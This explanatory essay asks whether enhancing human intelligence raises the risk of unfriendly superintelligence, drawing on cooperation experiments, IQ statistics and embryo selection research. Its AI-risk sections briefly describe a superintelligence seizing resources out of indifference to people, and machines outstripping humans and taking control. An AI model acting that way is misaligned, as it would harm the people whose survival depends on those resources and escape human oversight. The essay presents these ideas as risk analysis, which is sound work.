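# Whether enhancing human cognition to build a utopia raises the risk of unfriendly superintelligence

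## The argument, step by step

Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate increase in people's ability to solve problems by thinking, in living adults or in future children. The methods range from schooling and infant nutrition to drugs, brain implants and the genetic selection of embryos. Some advocates hope that people far more intelligent than those alive today could design institutions (governments, courts, markets, scientific bodies) that work much better than any so far and keep working. Here, a utopia means a society with such institutions, even if it is imperfect. The worry is that enhancement would continue until it produced minds that people cannot control.

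The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, suggested that human brain power is the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), applies a similar idea to government in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Benson-Tilsen points out that a country has one government at a time and that it changes slowly, so nobody can try a hundred constitutions for a century each and keep the best. Designers who get one or two attempts have to work from theory and foresight, which requires ideas that no one has had yet. More brainpower would supply more ideas, but several people had asked him whether it would also supply more clever people to build dangerous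 AI.

Written out in full, the worry has six steps:

1. Limited intelligence holds back better institutions.
2. Enhancement can lift that limit.
3. Competition carries enhancement past the level that better institutions would need.
4. The process ends in superintelligence, either because enhanced people build AI sooner or because they become superintelligent themselves.
5. That superintelligence is likely to be unfriendly.
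6. The risk of unfriendly superintelligence is therefore greater than it would have been without enhancement.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Most writers picture a machine, though step 4 allows for a biological one. A powerful mind is "unfriendly" if carrying out its goals would be disastrous for people, whether or not it means them harm. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue goals that people would endorse.

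Some of the six steps could be false without weakening the conclusion much. Steps 1 and 2 mostly supply the motive for enhancement. If bad institutions persist because powerful people profit from them, and intelligence has little to do with it, then the hope of a utopia fails. But parents and governments could want cleverer children for other reasons, and those children could still grow up to build AI. The competition in step 3 matters mainly if people are to become superintelligent themselves. Even without a race between enhancers, a generation enhanced only to genius level would contain many more people capable of AI research. A critic therefore has to answer both a short argument, that enhancement leads to more AI researchers and so to dangerous AI, and a longer one that includes a race to create superhuman people.

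The hope for utopia is also in tension with the worry about superintelligence. Excellent institutions would be good at stopping races and regulating AI, and Benson-Tilsen expects a richer and healthier society to be better able to oversee research and negotiate treaties. If enhancement produces the utopia first, the later steps of the argument become less likely, so the worry requires the danger to arrive before these institutions do.

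### What the IQ scale can measure

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) considers a strong enhancement, a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. He describes this as the distance from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius.

An IQ score is a rank turned into a number. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, order the results, and convert them so that the average is 100, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15, and the scores follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of people then fall between 85 and 115. If the curve held exactly all the way out, high scores would be this rare:

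| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

A gain of 30 points would thus raise an average person to a level that one person in 44 already reaches, which few would call genius. A gain of 50 points would be closer to what people mean by the word.

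An IQ of 200 has no clear meaning as a measurement. The bell curve used to define IQ implies one such person among 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. Test makers work with samples of a few thousand, so they can't calibrate questions for that level or rank anyone who reached it. IQ scores show rank, so 200 doesn't mean "twice as intelligent" as 100. Old reports of children with an IQ of 200 mostly come from a different scale, on which psychologists divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. In this debate, it is safest to read "IQ 200" as "much cleverer than anyone now living".

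A small shift in average IQ also greatly changes the number of people with very high scores. In the comments under Benson-Tilsen's second essay, a reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Someone objected in reply that test makers set the average of 100 in the richest and healthiest countries. With a world average of 90, the same calculation gives about one million. If everyone gained 15 points, people who score above 145 on today's scale would become about 17 times as common, so even a modest enhancement, if widespread, could increase the number of people able to do the hardest research.

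Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. He includes judgement, wisdom and political charisma, but not kindness or conscientiousness. He concedes that in practice enhancers would raise whatever they can easily measure, which is IQ. But IQ leaves out much of what his definition covers. That is a problem for the hope of building a utopia, since someone who designs a constitution may need judgement more than speed at puzzles.

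### Why a superintelligence could be unfriendly by default

The fifth step rests on two claims, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline of Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how capable a mind is does not determine what it ultimately wants. A brilliant mind could devote itself to curing disease or to calculating the digits of pi. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that minds with very different final goals will probably share some intermediate ones, above all acquiring resources. Calculating more digits of pi takes more computers, which require energy, metal and land, and people depend on the same energy and land to live.

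The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributed the danger to indifference rather than hatred, because human survival requires scarce resources and an AI may have other uses for them.

The orthogonality thesis alone shows only that a superintelligence *could* be unfriendly. Showing that this is likely requires two more premises, that few possible goals leave much room for people and that nobody yet knows how to reliably give a machine one of those few. Authors differ on how likely a bad outcome is. In 2009, Bostrom called it an open question whether the consequences of superintelligence would be good or bad. The outline of his 2014 book describes catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome". In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade.

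The reasoning above concerns machines. An enhanced human starts with human goals, so the orthogonality thesis applies less directly, and step 5 needs separate support if the superintelligence is a person. That support might come from value drift, a gradual change in a mind's goals as the mind grows or someone modifies it.

### Greater than what?

Step 6 compares two worlds, one with enhancement and one without. Let U stand for the arrival of unfriendly superintelligence and E for a world in which people pursue enhancement. The claim is then

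P(U | E) > P(U | not E),

that is, U is more probable with enhancement than without it. Steps 1 to 5 bear only on the left-hand side. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that enhancement would lead to unfriendly superintelligence with a probability of 60 per cent. That sounds like reason enough to forbid it. But if people with ordinary brains were going to build such a thing anyway, with a probability of 80 per cent, enhancement has cut the risk by 20 points. If the figure without enhancement were 5 per cent, enhancement has multiplied the risk by twelve.

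The answer depends heavily on how one expects AI to go without enhancement, and the people most frightened of AI have the least room to argue that enhancement raises the risk. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades off. For someone who accepts that forecast and MIRI's view of the result, the risk without enhancement is already so high that enhancement can hardly add to it. For someone who expects AI research to stall well short of superintelligence, that risk is low, and enhancement might create a danger that would otherwise barely exist.

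They could still say that it makes things end badly *sooner*. "Raises the risk" can mean that the catastrophe comes earlier, becomes more probable, or both. If enhancement doubled the speed of all research, powerful AI would arrive decades early, but so would every discovery in alignment, and the chance of a bad outcome might not change. People would lose those decades, though. Forecasts with a deadline obscure this difference, because anything that brings an event forward raises its probability "by 2100", even if its long-run probability stays the same.

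Whether enhancement raises the odds of this outcome depends more on relative speed. Benson-Tilsen asks whether enhancement would most speed up research that makes AI more powerful (capabilities research), research on alignment, or the slow work of persuading and regulating. On one argument he lists, even an equal speed-up would not be reassuring, because if alignment was going to lose the race anyway, it would lose sooner. The speed-up is also unlikely to be equal, since most lawmakers and voters would be unenhanced and would still need their usual time to understand a new danger.

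Benson-Tilsen's quickest reply to the worry is the reversal test, which he takes from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Humanity presumably wouldn't be safer if people were less intelligent. It would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He admits that this is no proof, and his second essay contains a decent objection to it. Existing laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could overwhelm them. The test compares levels of intelligence, but much of the worry is about the transition between them, which could be dangerous even though a world of geniuses might be safe once it had settled down.

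### Where the steps come from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea of runaway improvement. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, records Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines, once they could think, would probably soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, explained how this could happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

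Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added human enhancement to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought competition would defeat any ban. He had hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly the safer route, but he did not.

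Attention then shifted to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned against assuming too early that one understands AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, returned to human enhancement. He doubted that friendly AI was so hard that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it. His main concern was that enhancement would speed up economic growth and science in general, and he leaned, with regret, towards thinking that a slower world had better chances. According to the seminar outline, Bostrom's 2014 book treats enhancement as dangerous as a path to superintelligence, but useful because cleverer people could better work out how to control one.

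Benson-Tilsen comes closest to posing step 6 as a comparison, in two essays. In the first, from November 2025, he explains why he expects enhancement to lower existential risk from AI. In the second, from 2026, he collects every reason he could think of why enhancement might raise that risk, including several he does not believe.

The six steps combine arguments that these authors made separately, and no single text contains all of them. Vinge comes closest, since he covers competition, superhuman minds by either route, and the danger they pose. But he does not start from the hope of better institutions or ask whether the danger would be smaller if people did not enhance their own brains. Benson-Tilsen asks that question, but mainly about the danger from AI and hardly at all about the danger from people who become superintelligent themselves. At least one of these authors thinks the conclusion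 is false.

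## Whether smarter people would build better institutions

The hope of a utopia depends on the first two steps of the argument, that limited intelligence holds institutions back and that enhancement could lift that limit. Smarter people might design better rules, cooperate better under existing rules, or choose better leaders and policies. The evidence on cooperation is by far the strongest because economists can study it in laboratory experiments, whereas they can't run controlled trials of constitutions.

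### Cooperation in a repeated game

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave each player these payoffs, in points that they later exchanged for money:

| Player's choice | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
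|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

If two people play only once, defecting earns a player more points than cooperating, with 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. Two players who reason this way get 25 points each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. In the main experiment, each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a player could always expect an average of three more. Suppose the partner will cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. Defecting now gains the player 2 points but loses 23 (48 minus 25) in every later round, or about 69 in all. Cooperating is clearly the better plan, provided the player considers the later losses when deciding whether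 to defect.

Institutions often require the same kind of restraint. Someone who pays their taxes or accepts an election defeat gives up something now and benefits only if others keep doing the same.

The players were students at the University of Warwick, almost none of whom had studied game theory. They took an intelligence test made up of abstract patterns and came back two days later to play. The experimenters had put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another without telling them. For 45 minutes the students played one repeated game after another, each with a new partner from their own group. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Their rates then diverged until the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 per cent.

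The higher scorers don't seem to have been nicer people, since both groups gave similar answers in a questionnaire afterwards about whether they cooperated because it felt right. In other sessions the chance of a further round was only 50 per cent, so a player who defected could expect to lose 23 points instead of 69. Both groups cooperated little in those sessions, apart from one unusual session of high scorers.

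According to Proto and colleagues, much of the gap arises because lower scorers more often defect right after a round in which both players cooperated, when there is nothing to punish. Psychologists call a similar mistake "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but doesn't apply it when it's needed. One such defection provokes retaliation, which disrupts the following rounds, so a small difference in error rates grows into a large difference in cooperation.

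The same researchers also tried the stag hunt, a game in which nobody can gain by abandoning a cooperating partner, even for one round. Both groups quickly learned to cooperate and continued to do so. Intelligence made a lasting difference only where cheating offered an immediate reward. Rules that remove that reward might therefore increase cooperation as much as smarter citizens would.

Later studies have supported the main result. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) used the same payoffs with 214 people in Heidelberg, who played up to 42 games and 151 rounds. A gap again opened with practice, although this time the lower scorers also improved. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) closely replicated the Heidelberg study, with a sample large enough to have a 99 per cent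 chance of detecting effects of the original size. More intelligent players were again more likely to match their cooperation to their partner's, and they made fewer errors carrying out their strategies. Intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round.

The consistency of people's choices matters as well as their IQ. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) grouped people by consistency instead of IQ and found that cooperation approached 80 per cent in the most consistent quarter, against about 50 per cent among the rest.

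### When people of different ability mix

Societies don't sort everyone by test score, so the Heidelberg experimenters also ran mixed groups. Mixing helped lower scorers much more than it hurt higher scorers. In the first 20 games, lower scorers who played only among themselves cooperated about 22 per cent less often than people in the mixed groups and earned about 5.6 points less. Higher scorers who played only among themselves earned about 2.5 points more than people in the mixed groups, but that difference faded in the later games. Overall, mixing raised both cooperation and earnings.

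Some of the benefit of being clever thus went to other people. Anomaly and Jones (2020) use this idea to argue for enhancement in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*. A network effect occurs when each new user of something makes it more valuable to the others, as with personal computers. They think intelligence works similarly, because a person's prosperity depends so much on their neighbours. Neighbours vote on the laws everyone lives under. Their savings give local banks money to lend, and their mistakes at work can ruin a product that thousands of colleagues helped to make. On this view, parents who choose an embryo for its likely intelligence also do some good for other people's children.

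Anders Sandberg, who has written about enhancement with Bostrom, expects much of the benefit to go to people other than the person enhanced, through fewer costly mistakes, more tax revenue and more good ideas. He suggests that if everyone became 1 per cent smarter, daily life would hardly change but the economy might grow by a few per cent. That figure is a guess. If he is right about who benefits, some people may prefer to let others take the risks of enhancement.

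If network effects are large, the number of people who receive an enhancement matters, as well as how much each person gains. A few hundred new geniuses would barely change the average voter or taxpayer. A gain of a few IQ points for everybody would be too small to notice in any one person, but it would make every jury and electorate slightly smarter.

Higher scorers in the mixed groups were also less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected than they were in groups of other high scorers. Proto and colleagues built a model in which this response makes sense. In the model, forgiving players do well if partners rarely make mistakes. As mistakes become more common, harsher strategies do better, and a population can end up defecting all the time. Trust could therefore be harder to sustain in a society with a wide spread of abilities, even if everyone in it meant well.

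The players in Heidelberg did not know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told players roughly how their score compared with their partner's, and cooperation fell. Higher scorers cooperated less, and lower scorers more often received the 12 points for cooperating when their partner did not.

The researchers also used a game in which two players earn nothing unless they agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. The fair solution is to take turns. Once players knew the scores, higher scorers tried to force their own favourite, which gave them 48 points and their partner 25. When the partner's share was only 12, knowing the scores no longer disrupted agreement significantly. The researchers suspect that people with so little to gain were less willing to give way, and that the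 higher scorers expected this.

In the experiments, mixing helped the less able when participants didn't know each other's abilities. Outside the laboratory, people form some idea of how able others are, and an enhancement that parents paid for might be easy to notice. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence that an enhanced minority would be as generous if everyone could identify its members.

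### Leaders, voters and whole countries

Some evidence suggests that intelligence improves leadership. *Leadership under the shadow of the future* (2023) describes an experiment in which more intelligent leaders were less likely to free-ride, or leave others to pay for something that benefits the whole group. In simulations based on the players' strategies, contributions and profits also rose with intelligence. But a country would benefit only if clever, public-spirited people reached office, and this experiment can't show that cleverer voters would elect them.

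Anomaly and Jones think that smarter voters would choose better. People with higher IQs tend to know more about government. In the United States they are also more likely to favour market-oriented policies, even among people with similar incomes and education. Anomaly and Jones count this as an improvement, but a reader who thinks that markets need tighter control could expect it to make policy worse. The claim about knowledge is easier to accept, since voters who don't know what a government has done can hardly reward or punish it.

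The economist Garett Jones had already argued more broadly, in his book *Hive Mind*, that people's prosperity depends more on their nation's average test scores than on their own. In the cross-country studies that he and Anomaly cite, which fit this view, countries with higher average scores tend to have less corruption and better economic institutions, after the usual statistical adjustments. In two of the papers, the pattern also appears when the researchers use international school test results instead of IQ.

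These correlations don't show what causes what. Rich countries can pay for schools, clean water and good food, all of which raise test scores. They can also pay judges and officials enough to make bribes less tempting. And a competent government runs better schools, so good institutions may produce high scores instead of the other way round. Researchers can adjust for income or years of schooling, but they have fewer than two hundred countries to compare, and in most of them wealth, health, education and government improve or decline together. School tests add to the problem because they measure something that governments directly provide.

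The IQ figures are also poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who compiled the best-known set, relied for many countries on small, unrepresentative samples. For countries with no test results, they estimated the average from neighbouring countries. Such figures could easily be off by several points, and errors of that size can create or hide a correlation.

Korea shows how far institutions can diverge for reasons other than a difference in average intelligence. When the Allies divided the country in 1945, people on both sides had the same language and much the same history. One half became a hereditary dictatorship and the other eventually became a democracy. Test scores today would probably be higher in the South, where children eat better and have freer access to knowledge, and a reader could mistake this result of the division for its cause.

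### Ignorance and conflicts of interest

Institutions fail in at least two ways. Sometimes the people in charge want to fix a problem but don't know how. In the late 1840s, London officials believed that foul air spread cholera, so during an epidemic they flushed sewage into the Thames, where many Londoners got their drinking water. Better understanding later corrected this mistake.

In other cases everyone concerned knows the remedy, but someone with power would lose by it. Legislators in many American states draw the boundaries of their own districts, and they can draw them to protect their seats. Britain, Canada and Australia give the job to independent commissions. An American legislator may understand such a commission perfectly well and still oppose it because of a conflict of interest, which learning more about boundaries won't remove.

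Benson-Tilsen argues that a country gets too few tries at a constitution to learn by experiment. This argument is strongest where institutions fail because of ignorance. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he adds that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, for example, but it takes a surgeon to make the cut useful. He infers that more intelligence would help people who are trying to do good more than it would help people who merely want a large effect.

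The cooperation experiments offer little support for the idea that clever people get institutions right at the first attempt. Higher scorers had no early advantage and pulled ahead over dozens of short games, in which they saw the result of every choice within moments. People who design a constitution may wait decades to see how it works. But a player's first move against a stranger is a crude measure of foresight, so the lack of an early advantage doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen. Whether more intelligent people design better rules is still largely open.

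Greater intelligence might also ease some conflicts of interest. Anomaly and Jones write about "Coasian intelligence", after the economist Ronald Coase. If people bargain well and bargaining costs little, they can find a deal that leaves everyone better off than a bad rule does. A group that profits from the rule could accept compensation for giving it up. Smarter people would see such deals sooner, and more patient people would care more about the long-term gain.

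This works best among a few parties who expect to keep dealing with each other. A national reform can involve millions of people, many of whom have reason to hide what they would accept. The bargain must also be kept, and a ruler who gives up power in return for a pension cannot enforce payment once the power is gone. In a rough parallel, high scorers in the Warwick sessions mostly failed to cooperate when the game was likely to end soon.

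Enhancement could also make conflicts of interest worse. It can help a tax official close more loopholes, but it can also help a tax adviser, who often earns more, find new ones. The public may gain nothing if both improve equally, and the adviser's clients gain the advantage if only the rich can buy enhancement. Benson-Tilsen recognises that a small group with exclusive access to an empowering technology could use it to escape regulation. He expects enhancement to strengthen democratic control, but that depends on making it widely available.

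He answers complaints of this kind by arguing that if society turns intelligence to bad ends, working out how to repair society is itself a hard intellectual problem, which more intelligence would help to solve. That is partly right, since even a reform that depends on political courage needs somebody to think of it and somebody to win people over. But the same answer would fit any failing, and he also assumes that reformers would make better use of the extra intelligence than their opponents.

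### How much enhancement would be enough

In the Heidelberg experiment, the higher-scoring group had IQs of about 102 to 127 and came close to full cooperation. An average person would need to gain 15 points to reach the middle of that range, far less than the 30 to 50 points that count as strong enhancement. But the game is much simpler than running a country, so the experiment gives at best a rough lower limit on the gain needed. Still, Anomaly and Jones suggest that the social benefits of higher average intelligence may continue only up to some threshold.

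Designing rules calls for a different sort of enhancement. One person can invent a voting system that millions use but could not have invented. A few exceptional thinkers might therefore be enough, so strong enhancement looks most useful here. It also looks most likely to raise the risk of unfriendly superintelligence here, because someone able to devise a better constitution might prefer to do AI research.

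Many improvements need neither kind. Australian colonies introduced the secret ballot in the 1850s, and other countries copied it. A candidate who buys a vote can no longer check whether the seller voted as agreed, so bribery becomes a poor investment. The reform did not require voters to become cleverer or more honest, because it reduced the reward for cheating, as in the stag hunt.

Countries can also replace some foresight with trial and error. Anomaly and Jones suggest giving smaller political communities more freedom to experiment, so that others can copy what works. A city can test a new tax or a new way of choosing officials at much less risk than a whole nation. Such experiments don't help with institutions that exist only at the national or world level, such as control of an army or a treaty on AI, where mistakes do the most harm.

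If every country governed itself as well as the best-governed ones do now, billions of people would live better, and people wouldn't need higher IQs to describe the reforms required. The main obstacles would be opposition from those who stood to lose and the difficulty of transferring habits along with laws. Even complete success would fall short of a utopia, though. Improving on the best-governed countries would take ideas that no country has yet tested, and a shortage of intelligence is more plausibly an obstacle to that than to spreading reforms that already work.

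## How much human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

Designing institutions better than any that now exist might take much stronger enhancement than current methods provide. Those methods add a few IQ points at most, and the ones that might add 30 or more depend on techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

### Drugs, schooling and training

Caffeine, modafinil (a drug for people who can't stay awake) and stimulants prescribed for attention disorders can help healthy people concentrate, especially when they are tired. In trials, their effects on memory and reasoning are small and vary between tests. Computerised brain training makes people much better at the exercises they practise but does little for other kinds of thinking.

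Schooling has a better record: each extra year seems to raise IQ scores by one to five points, though part of that gain may come from practice at the kinds of tasks used in the tests. Removing lead from paint and water and adding iodine to salt also help, because lead exposure and iodine deficiency damage developing brains. These measures do little for well-fed children in good schools, so they raise average intelligence more than the highest levels.

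Evolution gives a general reason to expect little from drugs that enhance intelligence. If a small change in brain chemistry made people much cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would probably have made that change already. A change with a drawback could still help if the drawback no longer matters. For example, a brain that used more energy might once have caused its owner to starve in a bad winter, but today that person could eat more. People also differ widely in intelligence, partly because of their genes, which gives genetic methods a further advantage, since they can favour existing variants instead of inventing an improvement.

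### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb a few days later. Many clinics already remove a few cells from each embryo to look for missing chromosomes or single-gene diseases. In embryo selection for intelligence, a laboratory reads the DNA in the same cells and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

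The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = (expected best of n draws from a standard normal) × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here n is the number of embryos. The first factor is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. R² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score captures through direct genetic effects, meaning the effects of people's genes on their own development. The formula takes a square root because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

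R² is divided by two because siblings differ less than strangers do. Each parent has two copies of nearly every gene and passes on one of them at random, which produces about half the genetic variance in a population, all of it within families. The other half comes from differences between couples, which a couple can't select on when choosing among their own embryos.

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the calculation is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or 1.54 × 3.35, which gives about 5 points. Other values give these gains in IQ points:

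| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Additional embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten to 1,000 only doubles the gain, because embryos with higher scores are increasingly rare. At an R² of 0.10, a gain of 30 IQ points would take more than a billion billion embryos. Even at 0.50, it would take about 20,000.

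The best-known optimistic estimate, from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), is an expected gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, this estimate assumes that the predictable differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula above, that corresponds to an R² of 0.50, which no existing score approaches.

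In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score with an R² of about 0.04. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The best of ten embryos was about 3 points above average, and the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, was about 2.5 points above. The two estimates use much the same mathematics, and nearly all the difference between 11.5 and 3 points comes from the accuracy of the score.

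These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ. The chosen child had an expected IQ of 106 and a 95 per cent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, compared with a range of 73 to 127 without selection. The chosen child still had about a one in four chance of a below-average IQ. The researchers also looked at 28 real families with about ten grown-up children each. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, although scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence.

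Losses during IVF also reduce the gain. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, in which case the parents use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that used the best score available in 2016, estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. After allowing for the losses recorded in two groups of patients, it estimated gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points.

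### What companies sell in 2026

Parents can already pay to have embryos selected by polygenic score, and the first baby selected this way was born in 2020. The American company Orchid screens embryos for disease risk, and its competitor Herasight also predicts IQ. Fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists several professional societies that have warned that the screening isn't ready.

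Someone buying embryo selection most needs to know how well a genetic score predicts IQ differences within families. A score can predict IQ among strangers partly by picking up differences in their upbringing. For example, if some variants are more common in a group that happens to be rich and well schooled, the score will count them as favourable even if they have no effect on the brain. This part of the prediction doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos, which would grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses tests on pairs of siblings, which show how much predictive power remains when family background is the same.

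Herasight has published such a test. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, and excluded those siblings from the data used to build it. Across families, the score correlated at about 0.41 with results on a short reasoning test. Between siblings, the correlation fell only to 0.36, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.13 and a gain of nearly 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos.

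The company thinks the true gain is larger. The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get rather different scores. This random error weakens any correlation with the scores. After a standard correction for it, R² rises to about 0.20 and the gain from ten embryos rises to about 7 points.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, estimates that selecting among ten embryos with an ideal score of the present type could gain at most 6 IQ points. That ceiling comes from a large study of siblings, in which common genetic variants explained 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. Herasight's result lies just below the ceiling before it is corrected for the unreliability of the test, and above it afterwards. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, and they disagree partly about whether to make that correction.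 The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about a child's ability than about the result of one short test, but it relies on knowing how unreliable the test is. The essay also notes that when people retake an IQ test after a month, their two scores differ by 8 points on average.

More troubling, one of its analyses found that variants associated with higher IQ in the people who carried them tended to be associated with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but who didn't inherit them. Nobody has a convincing explanation, but the data behind these scores may contain distortions that researchers don't yet understand.

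Outsiders can't fully check Herasight's figures, because the company kept its algorithm secret for commercial reasons. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the details, and one recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editor published it anyway, but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the score's accuracy. Herasight repeated its analysis with a score built from public data, which supports its methods but can't confirm how good the commercial product is. Herasight's own *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* warns that customers will struggle to judge results unless firms are open about their methodology. Firms are under little pressure to be open. A commentary in Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that misleading advertisements seldom have consequences.

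The scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because the training data come mostly from Europeans. In Herasight's American sample, the association was about two-thirds as strong among African Americans, which would cut a gain of 7 points to less than 5.

RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* presents the Herasight study as good news for Herasight's customers, because choosing an embryo for higher cognitive ability would generally also mean choosing a child with better mental health and a more prestigious job. The link with occupation was found between siblings, but much of the evidence on mental health came from comparisons between families, so that link is less certain to hold between a couple's embryos.

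The oldest children chosen by any polygenic score are about six, so no one has yet seen how the selected children turn out. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, cautions that researchers have not fully tested such scores in embryos.

Parents may not take the full IQ gain that embryo selection offers. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who works for Herasight, says most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ because they also care about disease. If a couple gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the IQ gain would fall by about 30 per cent, from 5 points to 3.6.

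Small gains could still matter if many people had them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says it is unlikely that more than a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. If one in ten children gained 5 IQ points, their generation's average would rise by only half a point, but the number of people above 145 would rise by about 18 per cent. The increase would be noticeable in a university physics department, but people above 145 would still be rare in the general population.

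### Many eggs, many rounds

The number of eggs limits selection, since doctors can safely collect only a few at a time. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Anomaly therefore hopes for in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm in a laboratory from ordinary body cells. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but work with human cells is much less advanced. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilised them. About one in eleven developed long enough that a clinic might have transferred it, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

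A reliable technique would let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos. With an R² of 0.20, choosing the best of 100 would gain about 12 points. Repeated selection, also known as iterated embryo selection, could gain more. Carl Shulman described it in 2009, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought that each round might take six months or less. Nobody would be born until the last round, whereas farmers have to wait for animals to grow up before breeding from them.

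Slate reported that Shulman and Bostrom calculated that ten rounds, each selecting one embryo in ten, could add up to 130 IQ points. Ten rounds of 11.5 points would give 115, so 130 is best read as a generous ceiling. It also assumes an R² of 0.50. At 0.10, ten rounds of 5 points would give about 50, even if every round worked as well as the first.

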